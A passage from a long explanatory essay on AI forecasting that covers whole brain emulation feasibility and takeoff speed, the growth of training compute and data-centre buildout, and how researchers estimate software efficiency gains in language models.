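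A project with $1 billion could start 11 years earlier on the fast trend and would have reached level 4 in 2008. On the slow trend, it could start 19 years earlier and would have reached level 4 in 2023. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. The slow trend has therefore been much more accurate for general-purpose supercomputers. AI chips do more arithmetic per dollar, but less precisely. The 100,000 Nvidia chips in xAI's Colossus cluster could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a hundred times the level 4 figure.

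### How the last obstacle affects takeoff

If computing power is the last obstacle to brain emulation, the first emulation will need one of the largest computers in the world and may run slower than a living brain. The first AGI would also need such a machine if computing power were its last obstacle. If the machine costs $1 billion and lasts five years, the hardware for one emulated person costs $200 million a year, before electricity. A human professional might cost $100,000 a year. On the roadmap's trends, chips would need another 12 to 21 years of improvement to close that gap.

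Mouse emulations would also give plenty of warning of human ones. A mouse brain has about 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human brain, so on a given budget mouse emulations would become possible 11 to 19 years earlier.

Better software could shorten this gradual period. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to be more detailed than necessary, since nobody would know yet which details to leave out. Two of the workshop's participants thought the first ones might need level 8 or 9, while later ones could manage with level 4 or 5. Researchers could find out which details matter by removing them one at a time from a working emulation and seeing whether anything changed. Going from level 8 to level 5 would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 100,000, without any new hardware.

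Since 1994, the economist Robin Hanson has written about how cheap emulations would affect the economy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), employers make many copies of the most productive people, and competition between the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on. The number of workers can then grow as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson guesses that the economy would double about once a month. This growth would still depend on making more hardware, but the hardware industry could copy its workers too.

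If scanning is the last technology that brain emulation needs, a hardware overhang grows while people build the microscopes, because computing power keeps improving. The first complete scan could then run as many copies of the same person at once. The takeoff would be abrupt but hardly a surprise, because other people would notice such a large scanning project. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that, at current speeds, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. More money would speed up the project.

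A delay in neuroscience could make takeoff more sudden. Scans might sit unused for years because nobody could work out a property such as a synapse's strength from its image. Once somebody found a rule for doing this, it would apply to every existing scan. If that happened 20 years after the hardware was ready, hardware on the roadmap's slow trend would have improved enough to run about 1,400 emulations instead of one. Extra money does less to produce this kind of insight, and its timing is hard to predict. Animal emulations might also give less warning of human ones, since the same rule could make mouse and human emulations work at almost the same time.

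In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They thought, less confidently, that it might also help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations exist at the start. This could stop one person's copies from dominating, but it also makes a sudden takeoff more likely if the missing neuroscience arrives all at once. They paid particular attention to computer security, since anyone who can steal computing power can run emulations on it. They thought open development would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured open research.

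Emulation also lacks the overhang that comes from training, because an emulated person learned everything in a biological brain. The nearest equivalent is the compute needed to translate the scan. Imaging a human brain in cubes 10 nanometres across gives about 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes. If software needed a million operations per cube, translation would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to run one level 4 emulation for 38 years or one level 5 emulation for a day and a half. In the earlier example, the compute used to train the language model could run one copy of it for 143,000 years.

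This contrast may be too simple. Researchers may have to adjust a brain model's parameters until its activity matches recordings from real brains, which is a kind of training. Zanichelli and colleagues say this fitting can take a lot of compute, but they found no reliable general estimate of how much.

### What researchers can emulate now

The best evidence for copying a brain without understanding it comes from the fruit fly. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete adult connectome, or wiring diagram, after 33 person-years of human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, slowly leaking charge and firing when it reaches a threshold. Shiu's team fitted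 only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that the fly's sugar sensors drove a feeding muscle's neuron at a realistic rate. Of 164 predictions compared with real flies, 91 per cent were correct.

That is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted number, but the predictions mostly concerned two well-studied behaviours, feeding and grooming. The model leaves out most of the brain's slower chemical signalling, and its neurons do not fire until something stimulates them.

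In March 2026, a company called Eon Systems went further and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a body in a physics simulator. People on social media called it an uploaded fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputed this, and the Carboncopies foundation, which promotes emulation research, called for careful definitions and tests in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. The sceptics are right that the video proves little, because lifelike movement doesn't show that a model works the way the brain does. Vaxenburg and colleagues had already made a virtual fly walk and fly convincingly using an ordinary artificial neural network trained to imitate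 real flies.

The worm *C. elegans* is a better test of what limits emulation. It has only 302 neurons, biologists published its wiring in 1986, and any modern graphics chip could run an emulation of it. If scanning and compute were enough, a convincing digital worm should have existed long ago. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, but only for seconds at a time. Researchers still lack measurements of how many of its neurons and synapses respond to signals, and no simulation includes its neuropeptides, chemical messengers that affect much of its behaviour. There is also no standard worm to copy, since 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two individuals.

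Scanning of mammalian brains is also far behind. The largest fully imaged piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is about 0.2 per cent of the brain and contains some 120,000 neurons. The largest such piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the organ. When the human data were first released, people had checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells.

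Much of this is a matter of money. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. AI has since cut those errors at least tenfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues now expect correcting them to cost about as much as imaging, at least for pieces of a few cubic millimetres. The total cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

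Computer simulations have come much closer to the scale of the human brain. A 2021 model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer. Lu and colleagues later simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They inferred the connections from ordinary brain scans, which cannot show single synapses, so the simulation was a test of the computers rather than a copy of anyone's mind. It also had 48 trillion synapses, while estimates for a real brain start at 100 trillion.

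Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a cluster like Colossus could run a human brain emulation in real time if each neuron needs at most five compartments. Level 5 of the roadmap assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron and required 10²² FLOP per second, which would take up to a hundred such clusters. Computing power is therefore sufficient only if fairly crude models of neurons are good enough.

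Memory and communication between chips now limit large simulations more than arithmetic does. Simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which one chip can provide, but it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the best single chips had in 2025. Simulated neurons constantly send signals to neurons on other chips, and the connections between chips have improved much more slowly than the chips. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the load by a few orders of magnitude, but few researchers use them yet.

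Of the three inputs, neuroscience now lags most, particularly the ability to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Scanning a human brain is still far out of reach, but researchers know how to scan brain tissue, and the price is falling. Researchers cannot record the activity of every neuron in a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this will never be possible. They propose learning how structure relates to behaviour in worms, fish and flies, whose brains researchers can both record and map, and then applying this to mammals. Encouragingly, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex.

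Progress may be slow because, by one estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that human emulation is probably a few decades away, and Saad (2025) calls progress towards it modest compared with deep learning. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for scanning facilities. Since then, AI companies have built enormous data centres for their own purposes, and these would be available as soon as the neuroscience was finished. An emulation takeoff now looks more likely to be late and sharp than to be the gradual one that made emulation attractive.

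### Brain-inspired AI could come first

If neuroscience is the last obstacle, researchers will partly understand the brain long before they can emulate it. AI developers could use that partial knowledge immediately, and they would need much less compute than emulation does, because someone who understands an algorithm can run it without simulating the biology that implements it. Moravec estimated that matching the brain's function takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, while emulation at levels 4 to 6 of the roadmap takes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs a simple and powerful learning algorithm, emulation research might uncover it years before anyone could emulate a whole person.

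*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this objection, except when somebody else has already found the dangerous algorithms. Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene were less concerned. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that they concluded emulation research need not help AI much. Emulation can advance through better tools for measuring and copying brains, without anyone learning how the brain's algorithms work.

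That reply is convincing about scanning but much less so about learning. The models behind the compute estimates for Colossus leave out long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built that way could not form new memories and would make a poor employee. To fix this, researchers would have to find the rules by which experience changes synapses, which are very close to what Byrnes is looking for. Knowing these rules might still not be enough to build an AI, since a brain's abilities also depend on how its regions connect, but anybody with a connectome could study that too.

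In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg saw an advantage in getting insights early from neuroscience. If a lack of insights was holding AI back, they would bring AI while hardware was still scarce, making takeoff more gradual. That advantage has mostly gone now that the data centres exist. Even if emulation came first, it might not stay ahead for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon described joint work with Shulman in which emulation is not a stable end state, though it might help people build AGI safely.

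AI may well lead to brain emulation, rather than the other way round. AI already traces neurons through brain scans, which has removed much of the human labour that made a mouse connectome unaffordable. If AI also becomes good enough to do neuroscience, it will probably complete the work on emulation, and people will have had AGI for some time before they can run a copy of a human brain.

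## How fast the computing power for AI has grown

The computing power behind AI has grown much faster than early forecasts of human-level AI assumed, mainly because developers kept spending more on it. Those forecasts assumed that computing power would grow about as fast as chips got cheaper. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Across AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, before language models became prominent.

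The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 took in 2020. Companies now disclose little about training, so growth since early 2025 is less certain than earlier growth, and newer models may well have used more computing power than Grok 4.

### Where the growth came from

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast each one is and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that, for large models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 40 per cent of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter.

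This split understates the role of money, because faster chips also cost more. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100, from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar is therefore a better measure of technical progress. Epoch AI calculates from chip sales that it has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It rose by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In an older dataset, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the chips researchers typically used, which is growth of about 40 per cent a year.

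The cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold yearly growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and one quarter from more compute per dollar.

Lower-precision arithmetic has also made chips faster. Halving the bits used to store each number typically doubles the calculations a chip can do per second, but makes rounding coarser. Developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI believes that the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for training. The 49 per cent figure leaves this gain out, because it counts an 8-bit calculation as half a 16-bit one. Epoch AI notes that new formats have taken three to four years to spread. A doubling in speed over that time adds about 19 to 26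 per cent a year. Including this gain would lower spending's share of the growth to about two thirds. The gain will run out, because 8 bits can be halved only three more times.

Longer runs have a limit too. Developers have lengthened them by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. This is part of the growth in spending, since a longer run uses more hours of chip time, but it doesn't require more chips. A developer who waits before starting a run, however, can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that together these multiply what a given budget achieves by G each year. A run that must end on a fixed date and starts t years earlier then achieves an amount proportional to

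t × G^(−t),

which is largest when t = 1/ln G. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35 times a year and software three times, so G is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, runs reach that length around May 2027, though the uncertainty runs from 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, unless developers added chips faster. They could also spread a run over several data centres, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

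### What would happen if budgets stopped growing

With a flat budget, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. If that doubles about every two years, compute grows about 1.4 times a year. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. An increase of that size takes less than three years when compute grows five times a year, but almost 14 years when it grows 1.4 times a year.

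The slowdown would not be immediate. Chips last for several years, so a company that buys the same amount every year keeps adding to its stock until the old chips wear out. It could also give a larger share of its chips to a single training run.

In 2010, Sandberg expected that if hardware was the last obstacle to AGI, progress would follow Moore's law. Developers have since increased the computing power used for AI much faster than Moore's law by spending more, but their spending can keep growing this quickly only until AI takes up as much of the economy as investors will support. If AGI mainly needs more scale, it is therefore more likely to arrive in a given year while budgets are growing quickly than in one after they level off.

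### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but it probably took less compute to train, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues. If OpenAI had kept to its usual pattern, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

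Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods allowed roughly the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining now needs $20 million, with $2 million of later training in both cases. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were already ahead in coding.

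Savings like these don't last long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for this later stage of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the stage would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months. The next tenfold increase would multiply the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it probably did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). At a third of their rated speed, that many chips would supply about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, more than was used to train Grok 4.

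The episode also shows a weakness in the fivefold trend, which tracks the models trained with the most compute even when they are not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Hardware scaling therefore contributed less to the final training of the best models in those years than the trend suggests. Total research compute still rose, because experiments also need chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

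Running finished models also takes more and more compute, because reasoning models write long answers and AI agents can work for hours. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record investment isn't buying enough compute to meet that demand. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, although the chips were better value than before.

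New hardware is improving faster at running AI agents than its gains in arithmetic speed suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute had grown by a factor of 2.6. The estimate also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which might limit how many copies of an AGI could run at once.

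### What limits further growth

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Epoch AI found that, at these four companies and Oracle, capital spending was growing by 70 per cent a year and cash from operations by 23 per cent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion a year to $1.2 billion by early 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by issuing shares.

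So far investors have been willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind new chips and data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the unprotected part, which is repaid last. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. But the arrangement depends on suppliers that profit from the boom. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose sales and have to pay out on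 its guarantees at the same time.

Electricity and construction are harder to speed up. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. At the latter rate, a one-gigawatt record would grow to about 28 gigawatts in four years. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts today.

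A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of what will open by 2028 is already planned. The largest site now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, compared with a fourfold increase on the recent trend. Local opposition could delay sites further, as residents object to higher electricity bills and water use. On the recent trend, the largest site's capacity would more than triple during a one-year delay over permits.

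Chips are scarce too. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

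American export rules mostly affect who gets the chips, and they hold back Chinese developers much more than they hold back the largest training runs. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Spending on the H20 fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

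### How long growth can continue

Epoch AI's measurements support an optimistic projection in which the main trends continue through 2030. Data centres under construction can supply much of the compute this projection requires over the next two years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. A single nine-month run there could use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 80 times as much as Grok 4. For a run ending in September 2028, the trend of fivefold growth a year would require about 170 times as much as Grok 4. One site could therefore supply about half the compute needed, and developers can combine sites.

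Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) casts more doubt on growth after that. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the world's total because together they used only 15–20 per cent of its AI compute. If they start at 20 per cent and these growth rates continue, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. Their computing power could then grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

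For computing power to keep growing fourfold a year from that point, investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving by 49 per cent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than 15 per cent of today's world output. That is plausible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

The table compares four possible rates of growth in training compute from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030.

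| What happens | Growth per year | Total growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| All the trends continue | 5× | 625× |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | about 160× |
| Training grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | about 40× |
| Budgets stay flat | 1.5× | about 5× |

Computing power for AI will probably grow three to five times a year through 2028, because companies have already planned and financed many of the data centres. By about 2030, growth will probably slow to 2.5 times a year or less, unless AI brings in enough money to keep investment growing much faster than the economy. Capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so if budgets stayed flat, hardware would add about a quarter as much capability each year as it does when computing power grows fivefold. Faster progress would then have to come from software.

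## How software progress is measured

Researchers have to infer software efficiency from the models that developers train. One way is to pick a level of performance and track how much less compute developers need to reach it each year. Another is to gather data on many models and fit a formula in which performance depends on both compute and the date.

Researchers report software progress either as a yearly multiple or as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for the same performance falls by half. If the halving time is H months, efficiency is multiplied by 2^(12/H) each year. That multiple is about 1.7 for a halving time of 16 months, about 2.8 for eight months, and 8 for four months.

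### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

Researchers were comparing progress in software and hardware before deep learning came to dominate AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected results on logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a kind of optimization) and machine learning. MIRI, the research institute that published the report, wanted the data for its work on intelligence explosions. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware. Counted in doublings, software would then account for a third to a half of all progress. Most improvements were small, so progress looked fairly smooth from year to year.

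Grace's data were noisy, and some of the estimates took a lot of judgement. Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that, for chess and Go, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware raises a program's rating, then credited software with the remaining improvement. Grace thought the results were probably too optimistic, since people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast. Machine learning did not look especially promising at the time. AI Impacts' summary of the report describes steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, though some vision tasks had begun to improve faster.

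Hernandez and Brown, who were both at OpenAI, made a cleaner measurement for image recognition. They started from AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 79.1 per cent of the test images, the right label was among its five best guesses.
2. They trained newer networks on the same photographs until each one matched that accuracy.
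3. For each network, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.
4. They plotted the lowest total so far against the date.

By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as much calculation. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while Moore's law alone would have made the training only 11 times cheaper over the same period.

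Even this careful comparison depends on small choices. When Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the learning rate fell during training, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four. AlexNet also reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Had its designers stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Other tasks gave different rates. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years.

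Hernandez and Brown then combined software and hardware progress. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on their image test grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed about 20 per cent of that growth. They thought this share was too low, because a fixed-score test measures only the progress made after somebody first reaches the score. It leaves out the advances that got AlexNet there. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo did. A test that starts with AlphaGo omits this gain, but gains that make a new ability feasible for the first time matter most for predicting AGI.

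Few people can afford to retrain the leading language models, so researchers rely on published scores and estimates of training compute. For each level of capability, they find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, draw a line through them and measure its slope. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and warns that many of the lines have only a handful of points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million times (5¹²) a year. Taking the median over many levels of capability removes such extreme results, but the estimates are still noisy.

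If developers distilled some of the record-setting models from larger ones, the line measures how quickly others can catch up and is a poorer guide to how fast the best models improve. Governments that regulate AI by training compute need to know the catch-up rate because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, they would have to keep lowering their thresholds as dangerous models needed less compute to train.

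### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Fixed-score comparisons use only the models that set records. Ho and colleagues wanted to include the others too, and their 2024 study of language models is the best-known use of the statistical method. They collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023, 231 of which had enough information. Keeping at most three per paper removed about 50 of those. They measured performance by loss on standard test texts, mostly from Wikipedia.

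They began with a scaling law that has separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β.

As before, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L∞ is the floor on the loss; a, b, α and β are constants. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to the finite amount of training data.

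Next, they assumed that better software works like having a larger model and more data than one really has. If t is the number of years since some reference date, then

effective parameters = N·e^(ut) and effective data = D·e^(vt),

where u and v are growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law gives the augmented version:

L = L∞ + (a/N^α)·e^(−pt) + (b/D^β)·e^(−qt), with p = αu and q = βv.

Fitting this formula to the models gives the exponents α and β, and the rates p and q at which the two error terms shrink each year when N and D stay fixed. The doubling times follow from those four numbers. Effective data double when e^(vt) = 2. Since v = q/β, that takes

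T_D = (β/q)·ln 2 years,

and effective parameters likewise double in T_N = (α/p)·ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 13 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. The compute needed to reach a given loss would halve in the same time.

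Because the calculation divides by β, an error in estimating how much extra data lowers the loss can greatly change the estimate of software progress. Suppose the data term shrinks by 2.6 per cent a year. If β is 0.04, adding data lowers the loss slowly, so the improvement is equivalent to doubling the data every 13 months. If β is 0.37, adding data lowers the loss much faster, so the same improvement is equivalent to doubling the data only every ten years.

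Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. To compare them, they left out one model at a time, fitted each version to the others and checked how well it predicted the missing model's loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

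They also concluded that scaling had contributed more than software. At their estimated rate, software progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Software therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance itself to scaling. Scaling's share was about 59 per cent between two early designs from 2012 and 2016, but 93 per cent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They saw no sign that software progress had slowed, and thought the most likely reason for the increase was a rapid rise in spending on compute.

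The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No two models in the data show a gain close to that large. Some innovations help only at large scale, so applying every modern improvement to a tiny model might not make it match a model thousands of times larger.

Because compute and software rose together, this method has trouble telling their effects apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by measuring the effect of compute separately. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

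capability = k·ln C + b,

where C is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute, so the slope of a line through them is k. It averaged 0.168. With k known, they could calculate b for every model, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much each year.

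Each family has only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family supplies k. The original Llama gives a gain of 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. When they also include statistical error, their estimates range from no progress to 50 times a year.

### Current estimates

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI. His best guess was that software improves tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Unlike most of the studies, this guess covers the whole of training. Ho stressed that his guess might change from day to day, and he was more confident in the vaguer claim that software improves "several times per year".

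A simple comparison supports that claim. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. We can roughly estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match its score from how MMLU scores rose with compute in older GPT models. This suggests an efficiency gain of two to five times a year, which compounds over five years to a wide range, from about 30 to 3,000 times.

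Developers can differ widely in training efficiency at any one time. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that its pretraining was more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading open models. Magic trained a series of models of increasing size, measured how well they predicted text held out of their training, and fitted a scaling law to the results. It needed about 50 times less compute than the Chinese company DeepSeek to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model (the model before any later training). That compute cost around $500,000 and was about half the amount used to train GPT-3.

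The advantage over DeepSeek was 48-fold on private computer code and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematical problems. On research papers, it ranged from 21-fold in mathematics to 120-fold in computer science. Magic wants its models to be good at programming and AI research, and deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. A developer with other priorities would get different multipliers from the same methods.

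Magic's figures also don't translate directly into a yearly rate. Its efficiency has risen 505-fold since late 2024, but the first 24-fold gain only brought it level with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest open model in that comparison. Efficient pretraining doesn't guarantee the best finished model either. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's largest model solved 72 per cent of a private set of competition problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 per cent and GPT-6 Astra solved all of them, presumably after far more reinforcement learning.

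Other researchers estimate much lower rates than Ho's guess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. It is based on the falling price of open models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and comes to 3.2 times a year. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about the pooled rate was the largest source of doubt about whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

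Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three sources with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. One is Ho and colleagues' study of loss, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the prices of running models. These could differ a good deal without any of them being wrong. Older estimates are also still cited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. The upper end of that range is well below that of more recent ones.

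### What could be wrong with the estimates

The most basic problem is a shortage of data. Estimates can only use models with a known release date, known training compute and a score on a test that researchers have used for years. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models get close to full marks on most tests within a year or two. When Ho's colleagues at Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 estimate with newer data, the central figure stayed at about three times a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64 times.

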